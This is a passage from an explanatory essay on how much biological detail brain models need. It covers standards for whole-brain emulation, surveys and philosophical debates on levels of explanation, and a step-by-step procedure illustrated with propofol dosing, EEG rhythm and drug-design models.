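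Researchers can test the assumption on a small piece of tissue. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest building a model in as much detail as possible, then comparing simpler versions with it to find out how much can be simplified before the behaviour changes. Billeh and colleagues' two models of the mouse visual cortex can be compared in this way. The test would not reveal the effect of a process missing from even the most detailed model.

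### A minimum standard

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli and colleagues) keeps the distinction between simulation and emulation, adds minimum requirements, and grades models on seven features. The table compares the most detailed grade with the minimum summarised on the website *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

| Feature | Minimum for an emulation | Most detailed grade |
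|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Nearly all the brain's neurons | Nearly the whole body |
| Connections | Accurate map of the synapses | Accurate map of the synapses |
| Cell types | Diverse | Diverse, possibly with non-neuronal cells |
| Neuron model | Point neurons | Compartment models |
| Timing | Fast enough for spikes | Microseconds or faster |
| Plasticity (changes in connections) | None stated | Full, including growth and loss of connections |
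| Neuromodulators | None stated | Several interacting systems with feedback |

The minimum is close to rung 4, but without the changing synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues stress that a model which meets it is only a candidate, and that researchers must separately measure how faithfully it matches the brain. A model that met only the minimum might be unable to form lasting memories, and would then begin to differ from the original brain as soon as that brain learned something. *Building Brains on a Computer*, a companion article from Asimov Press, notes that there is no official list of the components an emulation must have. Beyond this minimum, its author would require some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems.

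Under these rules, size alone doesn't make a model an emulation. In 2023 Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on a cluster of some 14,000 graphics chips. After fitting, the model's activity correlated at 0.75 with brain scans across the cortex. But the scans showed only roughly how strongly one small block of tissue connects to another, so the team had to fill in the individual connections statistically, which makes the model a simulation rather than an emulation. The fly brain model of Shiu and colleagues comes closer to an emulation, with real wiring, spikes and about 91% of the fly's neurons. That passes the 90% threshold for a "whole brain" in the full report but not the 95% threshold on the website. The model's neurons are identical except for their connections and whether they excite or inhibit, so it arguably fails on cell types as well.

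At this level of detail, memory and the speed at which chips exchange data now limit models more than computing power does. Lu and colleagues' model ran at least 65 times slower than a real brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model needs 1 to 3 million gigabytes of memory and about 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, the same speed that Sandberg and Bostrom's inputs imply for rung 4. The largest clusters built for AI can already exceed that speed, at least in theory.

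### Settling the question in small animals

Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. They list gap junctions, particular proteins, glia and neuromodulators among the open cases, and argue that only experiments can settle the matter. They propose a "detail-first" strategy, in which researchers record the activity of individual worms, zebrafish larvae and fruit flies, then map the wiring and molecules of the same animals. Researchers could then, for example, build one model with neuropeptides and one without, and check which better predicts the effects of activating a neuron.

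The same data would help researchers learn to infer what a cell does from its structure. In 2021 Holler and colleagues found that the size of a synapse in the mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that it will never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain individually, so emulating one would take many more rules like this.

The data are far from complete, even for small animals. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while resolving single spikes. The best recordings cover about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain and half of a worm's neurons, usually too slowly to separate spikes. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) estimates that emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and could happen within the decade. Muir (2026) suggests that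 it could happen in the next several years, in *How far are we from human brain simulation*, an Allen Institute article featuring Anton Arkhipov, a co-author of the 2025 report. Another co-author of that report, Philip Shiu, holds shares in Eon Systems, the company behind the embodied fly.

Results from a fly may not carry over to a person. Flies don't have the large pyramidal cells whose dendrites made Beniaguev and colleagues' simulated neuron hard to imitate, so a fly experiment couldn't show whether a human emulation needs to model those dendrites. The levels needed also depend on which behaviour the researchers test. A model may predict feeding without simulating changes in gene expression, but need to simulate them to predict what the animal remembers next week.

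Models of a living person's brain are limited by what doctors and researchers can measure. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* describes a 2026 review, led by Ruohan Zhang, of "digital twins", models of one person's brain that researchers keep updating with new measurements. Zhang's team argues that a twin's accuracy depends more on how detailed, complete and up to date the measurements are than on the number of simulated neurons. They recommend combining electron microscopy of small regions with statistical maps of cell types and an MRI scan of the whole brain. Such a twin could be useful in medicine, but without the person's own synapses it would not meet the minimum for an emulation.

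### Where neuroscientists think memories are stored

An emulation of a particular person has to include that person's memories, so the level it needs depends on how brains store them. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 312 neuroscientists, 33 of whom had published on the physical basis of memory and 279 of whom had contributed to a computational neuroscience conference. Of the respondents, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than in molecular details.

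Respondents disagreed about what someone would have to measure to read a memory from a static brain. Most thought it safe to ignore the atomic structure of molecules, and most thought it necessary to see structures about 500 nanometres across. They had no clear consensus on the scales in between, although a majority said that the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules would matter. This can be consistent with the 70.5% result, because the strength of a synapse depends partly on its receptors. Someone can believe that memories lie in synaptic strengths and also that measuring those strengths requires molecular data.

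Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked for probabilities, assuming that a laboratory had preserved an animal's brain perfectly.

| What might be possible in theory | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Decoding at least some long-term memories from the preserved brain | 41% |
| Emulating the animal, memories included, using its brain structure and recordings from other members of its species | 40% |
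| The same, but with recordings from that animal's own brain cells | 62% |

The answers behind the 41% figure clustered around 10% and 75%. The first two figures are also oddly close to equal, since reproducing all of an animal's memory-based behaviour should take much more information than decoding a single memory. Perhaps many respondents thought that a preserved brain keeps either nearly everything or nearly nothing. The rise to 62% suggests that they doubted whether the behaviour of an individual's cells can be worked out from structure alone.

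The median respondent gave a 50% chance of an emulated worm by about 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. These dates seem pessimistic compared with the hope of emulating an insect within the decade, but the standards differ. The survey defined an emulation as a copy that behaves indistinguishably from the original, whereas a model can meet Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum and still predict badly. Only 12% of the memory researchers and 7% of the others the team reached took part, so the sample may not be representative.

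### Copying without understanding

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that an emulation requires a database of the brain's parts and rules for how each part responds to its neighbours, but little understanding of the brain as a whole. If rhythms help the brain to combine information, for example, an accurate model of the cells will produce those rhythms whether or not the modeller knows what they are for. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that modellers need some knowledge of function to decide which data to collect and to test the result.

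Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023) that researchers will have to work out the brain's algorithms before they can reproduce it in a computer. One of his examples is the neurons that release oxytocin during breastfeeding. Every few minutes they fire together and release a pulse of the hormone, which makes milk flow. This behaviour is easy to describe, and researchers knew what result they wanted, but they took decades to build a model that produces the pulses from the properties of the neurons. The successful model, from 2008, had to include dendrites that release chemicals, although dendrites are usually thought of as inputs.

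Animals learn to avoid a food if they feel sick a few hours after eating it, but not if they feel sick within minutes or after several days. A 2015 study traced this to two chemical changes in the insular cortex. Both begin 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste, and one fades after about three hours and the other after about eight. A researcher who assumed that cells there respond only to the last few seconds of input could not explain why the same input produced different responses.

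Byrnes suspects that the brain has about as many kinds of part as kinds of circuit, which would weaken the argument that copying a brain is easier than understanding it because a few kinds of part make up a huge variety of circuits. Some receptors, for instance, set off chains of reactions inside the cell that can change almost anything about it, over almost any length of time. Humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes to specify the whole body, which Byrnes thinks limits the brain's distinct functional components to the low thousands at most.

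Byrnes's strongest argument is that mistakes are easier to find if you know what a circuit does. You can then judge whether a missing detail matters, and can perhaps replace it with something simpler. If you only copy the parts, you discover that a detail is missing when the whole model behaves incorrectly, and you have little evidence of which detail it was.

One reply is to measure more of the parts. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses the plan Byrnes was responding to, which involves expanding brain tissue so that microscopes can see finer detail, and labelling many kinds of receptor with fluorescent barcodes. The discussion identifies labelling as the step most likely to fail, because there may not be enough distinguishable barcodes. Even a complete map of receptors would not show what each one does inside each type of cell over several hours, and this is why Byrnes's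 examples are hard.

Modellers can test a simulated brain in parts instead of waiting for the whole simulation to go wrong. If researchers activate a worm's neurons one at a time and record the rest, they can compare the model with the worm connection by connection. This makes errors much easier to locate, and it doesn't require anyone to know the worm's algorithms. But nobody can do this in a living human brain, so a model of one would depend on rules learned in animals also holding for people.

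A third suggestion is to skip modelling the brain's parts and train a large network on everything an animal senses and does until it behaves like the animal. This needs much less neuroscience, but the result would be a simulation, and researchers would have little reason to trust it in conditions absent from the training data.

The fly model supports a position between the two sides. Shiu and colleagues used the wiring and one adjusted number to predict which neurons would trigger feeding, without first working out the circuit's algorithm. But they could recognise the model's errors, such as the missing effect of the Phantom neuron, only because experimenters had seen what that neuron does in real flies. Copying a brain therefore seems to require knowing how its parts affect behaviour, though not necessarily why the brain works that way. Byrnes and the other side agree that the first step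 is to map a human connectome.

### Choosing the detail by testing

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, would choose the level of detail by how closely the emulation's behaviour matches the original's, which they call fidelity. Modellers would look for the design with the highest fidelity that a given budget allows. Linssen and Koene work at the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, and they assume that it is feasible.

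The computing budget matters because every added detail takes more computation or memory. Halving the time step doubles the computation, but too long a step can make simulated neurons fire together when real ones wouldn't. Using fewer bits for each synapse saves a great deal of memory but loses precision. Linssen and Koene see no way to know in advance whether extra computing power would help more if used for a shorter time step or for more compartments per neuron.

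Some proposed tests of a brain emulation compare its activity with the original brain's, using measures such as firing rates, the gaps between spikes and how closely neurons synchronise. Others are standard psychological tests of memory, planning, language and movement, along with questions about the person's past. The emulation should match the original person's scores, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have trouble reading.

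The criterion for a match has to allow for people's scores varying from day to day. Suppose we set the pass mark on each test so that the original person would match their own earlier score 95% of the time. If the battery has 20 independent tests, a perfect emulation would pass all of them only 36% of the time (0.95<sup>20</sup>). Requiring a pass on every test would reject most perfect emulations, but a more lenient rule would accept some emulations that have lost a particular ability.

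Linssen and Koene acknowledge that no standard battery of tests exists, and that passing one would be necessary but not sufficient to show that an emulation had succeeded. Being uploaded might itself change someone's personality and goals, so they suggest testing soon afterwards. Small omissions could also add up without showing on any single test. They compare this to intelligence, which hundreds of gene variants each affect slightly.

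A battery of tests can also miss a detail that matters only in situations it doesn't include, such as when the person takes a drug. Zanichelli and colleagues want benchmarks to include interventions, such as switching chosen neurons on or off, as well as predictions of ordinary activity and behaviour. Researchers can try these interventions on both a fly and its emulation, but in a person they could try only the few that are safe.

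## How should a modeller choose levels for a given purpose?

Most models serve a narrower purpose than a whole-brain emulation, so they can leave out much more. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about how much, partly because they often don't say what the model is for.

### One experiment, several explanations

Mice sometimes link two memories that they formed close together in time. Bickle, De Sousa and Silva (2022), in *New research tools suggest a “levels-less” image of the behaving organism*, describe an experiment in which mice explored one box and then, hours or days later, a second. Two days after that, the mice received a mild shock in the second box. Mice that had visited the boxes seven days apart later froze in fear only in the second, but those that had visited them five hours apart also froze in the first, where they had never been shocked.

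The link seems to depend on shared cells. Neurons that store a memory stay more excitable for some hours, so they are likely to help store the next memory too. The receptor CCR5 becomes active in these neurons in the hours after learning and makes them less excitable. When the experimenters injected a molecule that activates CCR5 an hour before the second box, the mice no longer linked the two memories, though they still feared the box where they had received the shock. Switching on a light-sensitive version of the receptor also weakened the link.

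The philosopher John Bickle long argued that the molecules explain results like this one. In what he called "ruthless reductionism", experimenters change a molecule, measure behaviour, and explain the behaviour directly by the molecular change. He held that circuits and mental functions help researchers find the right molecule, but that the final explanation doesn't need them. In the 2022 paper, Bickle and his co-authors soften this view and now prefer a picture without levels, in which molecules, cells and circuits interact within a single system.

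The philosopher William Bechtel looks for the level of the parts whose activities produce the phenomenon. To explain the linked memories, he would probably start with the overlapping groups of cells, and bring in the receptor only to explain why the overlap depends on time. *The first two decades of CREB-memory research* (Bickle, 2021) reports that supporters of both approaches claim to account for the discoveries about CREB, the protein that makes these neurons more excitable.

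Craver and the philosopher David Kaplan hold that all the relevant details, and only those, improve an explanation. Which details are relevant depends on the contrast to be explained. Explaining why a mouse froze in the first box instead of exploring it may require only the shared cells, while explaining why it froze for 40 seconds instead of 30 may require much more. Critics had accused Craver of always wanting more detail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he replies that a complete explanation would often be unwieldy and that scientists have good practical reasons to omit details. *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations* (Miłkowski, 2016) applies a similar standard to the Blue Brain Project and to Spaun, Eliasmith's brain model, which performs eight tasks.

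Craver and Kaplan want a model's parts to correspond to real parts because a model can predict something without explaining it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a falling barometer, which predicts a storm but doesn't explain it.

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta defends some models that leave out the mechanism. A common example is normalisation, in which a neuron's response is its own input divided by the sum of a constant and the total input to a group of cells that includes it. With a constant of 1 and an input of 4, the neuron responds at 4/5, or 0.8, if the other cells receive nothing, and at 4/20, or 0.2, if they receive 15 in total. This equation fits cells in the mammalian visual cortex and in the fly's smell system, although different circuits carry out the division. Chirimuuta argues that the equation can explain why cells respond this way by showing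 what the division achieves, such as keeping responses within a usable range. Adding one circuit's mechanism would make the explanation less general.

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that a model can be both abstract and mechanistic. In their view, some artificial neural networks that imitate perception are good mechanistic models, even though these networks leave out most of the biology.

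The neuroscientist Bradley Love thinks no level is more real than another, and judges levels by their usefulness. In *Levels of biological plausibility* (2020), he complains that people who call a model "biologically plausible" usually mean that it fits the data they value. He wants them to name the data and compare rival models on it. He says it would be strange to criticise a high-level cognitive model for lacking ion channels, or the Hodgkin-Huxley model for not explaining how people sort objects into categories.

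Data from a lower level can still help to choose between higher-level models. Love and colleagues compared two theories of how people learn categories. In one, people compare a new object with a category's average member, and in the other, with the individual members they remember. Behaviour in the task didn't favour either theory, but changes in brain scans matched the second more closely. Love notes that the scans couldn't have suggested either theory, because ideas such as "average member" don't appear in scan data.

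Potochnik, in *Our World Isn't Organized into Levels*, doubts that nature has levels to choose from. Size, speed, composition and abstraction each sort things differently. Even composition gives a sodium ion no fixed level, since the ion can be part of an elephant or of a glass of salt water. Potochnik and McGill (2012), in *The Limitations of Hierarchical Organization*, suggest working with scales and looking for the range in which one kind of cause dominates. For instance, chance largely determines how a species spreads over a few metres, while climate largely determines how it spreads over a continent. A modeller who accepts this can still ask which variables a model needs, and use "level" only as a convenient name for a group of them.

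### What they still disagree about

Much of the dispute disappears once someone fixes the purpose, because all of these philosophers can accept the following examples. A curve fitted to past results may be enough to predict, from the time between visits, whether a mouse will link two boxes. A model must include the CCR5 receptor to predict the effect of a drug that blocks it, and must include the shared cells to predict what happens if an experimenter silences them.

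Bickle's earlier view and Bechtel's disagree about whether a model can go straight from molecule to behaviour, and an experiment could settle this for a given case. Suppose two treatments activate CCR5 equally but leave mice with different numbers of cells shared between two memories. The model can leave out the cells if both groups link the memories equally often, but not if the mice with more shared cells link them more often. This is Woodward's test of conditional irrelevance, with receptor activation held fixed.

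Another conflict concerns details with a small but real effect. Craver and Kaplan would include such a detail in the complete explanation of any contrast it affects. Love would drop it if it didn't improve the model's predictions, which is likely when the data are too sparse to estimate it well. Both can be right, because a complete explanation may include details that don't improve the predictions of a model fitted to only 50 trials.

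Craver and Chirimuuta disagree about whether an equation without parts explains anything. Comparing predictions can't settle the dispute, because it is about what counts as understanding, and two people could disagree about that while making identical predictions. But a modeller whose purpose is to understand a system has to take a side, because the answer determines when the model is finished.

### The purposes modellers have

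*Appreciating the variety of goals in computational neuroscience* (Kording, Blohm and colleagues, 2020) lists 12 goals that a brain model might have. They include helping patients, inspiring experiments, matching the brain's cells, matching its large-scale activity, matching behaviour, finding the best possible solution to a problem, being simple and being beautiful. The team asked 113 modellers to rate how important each goal was to papers they had written, 251 in all. The modellers rated interpretability as the most important goal and clinical relevance as the least.

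The ratings varied widely from paper to paper. Three underlying dimensions, which the team links loosely to scientific impact, biological realism and style, accounted for only 51% of the variation. The sample was small and not random, so the ranking may not hold for the whole field, but the ratings are still good evidence that modellers want different things.

Modellers who use the same mathematics can have different goals. Gunnar Blohm and Konrad Kording both use linear systems to model movement, but Blohm cares most about matching behaviour with simple mathematics, and Kording about whether the model is the optimal solution to a problem. Blohm, Kording and their colleagues believe that many papers are rejected because reviewers judge them by goals the authors never had. They recommend that authors state which goals they are pursuing and which they are not.

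Each goal also involves an assumption about levels. Someone who wants to match behaviour usually assumes this is possible without a deeper understanding of the brain, and someone who wants to match the properties of synapses assumes that these can be separated from large-scale activity. Such assumptions may hold for one quantity but not another, so modellers should test them.

### A procedure

The following steps turn the earlier definitions of necessary, sufficient and useful levels into tests.

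1. Name the quantity to predict, the accuracy required, the range of conditions and the interventions the model must handle.
2. Start with the coarsest model that has a variable for each of these.
3. Remove each level in turn to test whether it is necessary.
4. Add a level to test whether the existing ones are sufficient.
5. Check that the available data can fix the parameters the new level brings.
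6. Test the model on a perturbation that nobody used to fit it.

The interventions matter most in the first step, because the model has to contain whatever they change. The required accuracy matters because without it the modeller cannot tell whether a prediction has failed and has no reason to stop adding detail.

After removing a level, the modeller has to refit the remaining parameters. Otherwise the smaller model will look worse only because they were fitted with the missing part in place, as happened with the fly's shuffled wiring. Removing one part at a time can also mislead. If two potassium currents can each stop a neuron's burst, the model may still work when either is removed but fail when both are, so it helps to remove likely substitutes together.

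A modeller usually cannot check a model's accuracy under all the stated conditions and interventions, so a practical way to test whether its levels are enough is to add a finer one. If the finer model makes the same predictions in every case, including those nobody has measured, the coarse model is probably enough. Any cases where the predictions differ are worth testing by experiment. But a badly built addition may not improve the model even when the added level matters.

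A modeller can sometimes add detail without moving to a lower level. Papo and Buldú point out that the time it takes signals to travel between brain regions strongly affects the brain's rhythms. A model of whole regions can include this travel time as a single delay for each connection.

For the fifth step, *System-level brain modeling* (2025) distinguishes between parameters that modellers estimate from the data they want to explain and parameters they measure independently, such as a neuron's resting voltage. Adding a level is much safer if most of its parameters are measured independently. The paper also recommends that a model reproduce all its data with the same parameters. It cites the Rescorla-Wagner model, an equation for how animals learn to associate events, as one that fails to do this because it needs different parameters for different experiments.

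The last step requires predicting the effect of an intervention, which is the hardest of the three kinds of prediction. If the prediction fails, the model may be wrong, or the test may only lie outside the model's purpose. *System-level brain modeling* advises declaring a model's scope in advance, which makes it harder to dismiss every failure as out of scope.

### One drug, three purposes

Propofol is a common anaesthetic that makes most people unresponsive within about a minute of injection. It acts mainly by strengthening the inhibitory effect of GABA. The table shows the first step of the procedure for three people who might want a model of propofol. The accuracies are examples.

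| | Anaesthetist setting a dose | Researcher predicting the EEG | Chemist designing a safer drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Chance that the patient responds to speech | Frequency and location of the main rhythm | Gap between the dose that anaesthetises and the dose that harms |
| Accuracy | At most 5% still responsive | Within 2 hertz | Good enough to rank compounds |
| Conditions | Adults, no other drugs | Healthy volunteers, awake to unresponsive | Animals, then patients |
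| Intervention | Changing the infusion rate | Changing the dose or stimulating the thalamus | Changing the molecule |

### Setting the dose

The coarsest suitable model links the infusion rate to a concentration, and the concentration to the chance of a response. In the late 1990s Thomas Schnider and colleagues built a model of this kind from 24 volunteers. It divides the body into three compartments that exchange the drug, and adds an equation for the delay before the blood's concentration affects the brain:

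dC<sub>e</sub>/dt = k(C<sub>p</sub> − C<sub>e</sub>)

C<sub>p</sub> is the concentration in the blood and C<sub>e</sub> the effective concentration in the brain. The team estimated k at 0.456 per minute, so half of any gap between the two closes in about 1.5 minutes. A standard formula for the chance that the patient doesn't respond is

P = C<sub>e</sub><sup>γ</sup> / (C<sub>50</sub><sup>γ</sup> + C<sub>e</sub><sup>γ</sup>).

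C<sub>50</sub> is the concentration at which half of people stop responding, and γ sets how sharply the chance of not responding rises around it. Schnider's team estimated C<sub>50</sub> at 2.35 micrograms per millilitre for a 25-year-old, 1.8 for a 50-year-old and 1.25 for a 75-year-old. If we assume that γ is 5, a 50-year-old needs 3.24 micrograms per millilitre for a 95% chance of not responding. In the long run the pump only has to replace the drug that the body removes. A person of average size clears the drug from about 1.9 litres of blood a minute, so the pump has to deliver 3.24 × 1.9, or about 6.2 milligrams a minute.

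The removal test shows which parts of this model matter. Without the delay, the model would predict a 95% chance of no response as soon as the blood concentration reached 3.24. With the delay, the chance is 11% after one minute and 92% after five. The delay is necessary for deciding when surgery can start, but not for predicting a patient's state half an hour into a steady infusion. Without age in the model, everyone would get the dose for a 50-year-old, and 17% of 25-year-olds would still respond, more than three times the limit.

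Two large trials tested whether adding a measure of the brain's electrical activity helps prevent patients from remembering their operation. Both used monitors that turn the EEG, the voltage recorded by electrodes on the scalp, into a number that falls as anaesthesia deepens. Michael Avidan and colleagues reported in 2011 on about 5,700 patients who mostly received anaesthetic gases. Seven patients in the EEG group later remembered part of their operation, compared with two in a group whose doctors followed the concentration of gas in the breath. The same year, a Chinese trial studied 5,228 patients who received intravenous anaesthesia. Four of 2,919 patients with EEG monitoring remembered something (0.14%), compared with 15 of 2,309 without it (0.65%).

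A likely reason for the difference is that machines can measure anaesthetic gas in the breath continuously, while doctors usually have only a model's estimate of the propofol in the blood. The EEG is a useful level mainly when the drug concentration is uncertain.

A circuit model would improve the dose only if responsiveness depended on more than the concentration. Some evidence suggests it does. In 2010 Eliot Friedman and colleagues found that mice and flies woke from anaesthetic gases at lower concentrations than the ones at which they had stopped responding, and the difference was larger than a delay would explain. The concentration then lacks closure, because predicting the animal's state also requires knowing its previous state. But adding one variable, whether the animal was already unresponsive, might fix the model without modelling neurons.

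### Predicting the rhythm

In 2013 Patrick Purdon and colleagues slowly raised the dose of propofol in ten volunteers who were listening for sounds and pressing buttons. As the volunteers stopped responding, an alpha rhythm of about 10 hertz disappeared from the back of the head and another appeared at the front, along with very slow waves. The dose model does not include rhythms, so a researcher who wants to predict these changes has to add something that can produce them.

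A very small model of inhibition already gives a rough frequency. Suppose the excitatory cells of a circuit fire together and trigger a burst of inhibition. The inhibitory conductance starts at g<sub>0</sub> and decays with time constant τ, and the excitatory cells fire again when it falls to g<sub>c</sub>. The time between bursts is

T = τ ln(g<sub>0</sub>/g<sub>c</sub>).

If τ is 10 milliseconds and g<sub>0</sub> is 7.4 times g<sub>c</sub>, T is 20 milliseconds, which gives a 50-hertz rhythm. Propofol makes inhibition stronger and longer, so it increases both g<sub>0</sub> and τ. Doubling them lowers the frequency to 19 hertz, and tripling them lowers it to 11. Similarly, people show faster rhythms when lightly sedated and the frontal alpha rhythm when they stop responding.

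The formula doesn't include location, so it can't explain why one alpha rhythm appears at the front while another vanishes from the back. In 2010 ShiNung Ching and colleagues simulated the cortex together with the thalamus, which exchanges signals with it. Stronger inhibition slowed the cortex to the alpha range, the thalamus took up the same rhythm, and the loop between them sustained and synchronised it. In 2013 Sujith Vijayan and colleagues extended this work by including propofol's weakening of the H current, which helps to keep some thalamic cells active. In their model, the stronger inhibition creates the alpha rhythm at the front, but the loss of the one at the back depends on the weaker H current, which silences the cells that produce it.

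Modelling individual spikes may not be necessary. In 2012 Rikkert Hindriks and Michel van Putten reproduced the main changes in the EEG with equations for the average activity of populations of neurons in the thalamus and cortex. A model like theirs is the better starting point for a researcher who only wants to know the frequency to within 2 hertz.

The EEG alone can't determine the new parameters. The formula gives the same 11 hertz whether both numbers triple or inhibition lasts four times as long and is only 1.4 times as strong. Recordings of synaptic currents in slices of brain tissue can distinguish these cases, because they show directly how long the current lasts with and without the drug.

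Later experiments provided some data that had not been used to fit the models. In 2017 Francisco Flores and colleagues recorded from the thalamus and prefrontal cortex of rats under propofol and found synchronised rhythms in or near the alpha range, which is consistent with Ching's model. In 2021 André Bastos and colleagues stimulated the thalamus of macaques that were unconscious under propofol, and the animals partly woke up. As a harder test, a modeller could apply the same stimulation to the simulated thalamus and compare the changes in rhythm with those in the macaques.

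A model that passed would still be a poor guide to dosing in general, because ketamine also makes people unresponsive but doesn't produce propofol's frontal alpha rhythm.

### Designing a safer drug

Propofol can stop a patient's breathing and lower their blood pressure. A chemist who wants to avoid these effects has to change the molecule, so the model has to include the site where it binds. In 2020 Ryan Hibbs's laboratory published structures of a GABA receptor bound to propofol. The receptor is a ring of five protein subunits around a channel, and propofol sits in two pockets between neighbouring subunits, each next to a β subunit.

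A simple model of how the drug works assumes that it binds more tightly to the open channel than to the closed one. The chance that the channel is open is then

P<sub>open</sub> = 1 / (1 + L[(1 + C/K<sub>c</sub>)/(1 + C/K<sub>o</sub>)]²).

L is the ratio of closed to open channels without the drug, C is the drug's concentration, and K<sub>c</sub> and K<sub>o</sub> are the concentrations at which the drug fills half the pockets of closed and open channels, respectively. The square is there because each channel has two pockets. With L at 100, K<sub>c</sub> at 20 micromolar and K<sub>o</sub> at 2 micromolar, a drug concentration of 1 micromolar doubles the chance that a channel is open, from 1% to 2%.

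The formula shows that tighter binding doesn't necessarily make a drug safer. If a new molecule reduced both K<sub>c</sub> and K<sub>o</sub> tenfold, a tenth of the dose would have the same effect on every receptor with the same pocket, including those that control breathing. A safer drug has to affect some receptors more than others, and structure alone doesn't show which receptors do what.

Experiments on mice provide some of that information. Researchers changed one amino acid in the β3 subunit, which makes receptors containing the altered subunit insensitive to propofol. Rachel Jurd and colleagues reported in 2003 that propofol no longer stopped these mice from pulling back a pinched foot, and that it kept them unconscious for less time. In 2005 Anja Zeller and colleagues found that propofol hardly affected the mice's breathing either, though it still slowed their hearts and made them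 less active.

The anaesthesia and the breathing problem therefore depend largely on the same subunit. A drug that acted only on β3 might spare the heart, but it would probably still suppress breathing. To separate anaesthesia from suppressed breathing, a chemist would need to use some other difference between the cells involved, such as the other subunits in their receptors. The model needs to include the structure of the pocket, the distribution of receptor types among cells, and the responses of the whole animal. It can leave out the circuits in between as long as researchers measure their effects in animals.

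Calculations from structure alone are also too imprecise for this job. Binding strength depends exponentially on energy, so at body temperature an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole, which is typical of good methods, changes the predicted K by a factor of five. The pockets next to β2 and β3 are almost identical, and a real difference in K between them might be smaller than this error. The chemist would have to make the compounds and measure their binding.

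### Where the procedure fails

The procedure can only test conditions that someone has thought of. Schnider's model adjusts the rate at which the body clears propofol for weight, height and lean body mass. It calculates lean body mass with a separate formula, in which lean mass rises with weight up to a point and then falls. For a man 177 centimetres tall who weighs 200 kilograms, the formula gives a lean mass of 57 kilograms, less than for a man of the same height who weighs 77. The model then predicts that the heavier man's body clears propofol from 7.7 litres of blood a minute, which is four times the normal figure and more than most hearts pump at rest. A pump that followed the model would give him far too much propofol. The volunteers' data did not reveal this error because none of them was nearly as heavy.

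Modellers can reduce the risk by making a model reject inputs outside the tested range. They can also keep a level that currently adds nothing if a likely change would affect it. For example, many patients receive an opioid with propofol and therefore need less propofol, so a dose model should include an input for the opioid even if the first study didn't use one. This doesn't help with changes that nobody foresees. The procedure also gives little guidance on whole-brain emulation, because people building an emulation want it to work in all conditions and so can't finish the first step.

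Some levels also can't be measured in the people the model is for. Nobody samples the propofol in a patient's brain, so modellers infer C<sub>e</sub> from the drug's effects. Published estimates of k range from about 0.15 to 1.2 per minute, which imply half-lives from about five minutes down to 35 seconds. The estimates depend on the study, the measure of effect and the blood model used. Taking k from one model and the blood equations from another can give a worse prediction than either model on its own. A modeller can run the model with every plausible value of k and report the spread of predictions. If the spread is too wide for the purpose, a new measurement is needed, because choosing a different existing model won't help.

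The quantity to predict can be hard to observe. Patients and anaesthetists care about whether someone is conscious, but the dose model predicts whether they respond. During surgery a muscle relaxant often prevents any response. In one technique, a cuff around the forearm keeps the relaxant out of that hand so that the patient can still squeeze. Robert Sanders and colleagues used it in 2017 on 260 patients under general anaesthesia, and 12 (4.6%) squeezed on command shortly after doctors had put in a breathing tube. A dose model could meet its 95% target for responsiveness exactly, and its user still wouldn't know how many of the unresponsive patients were conscious.
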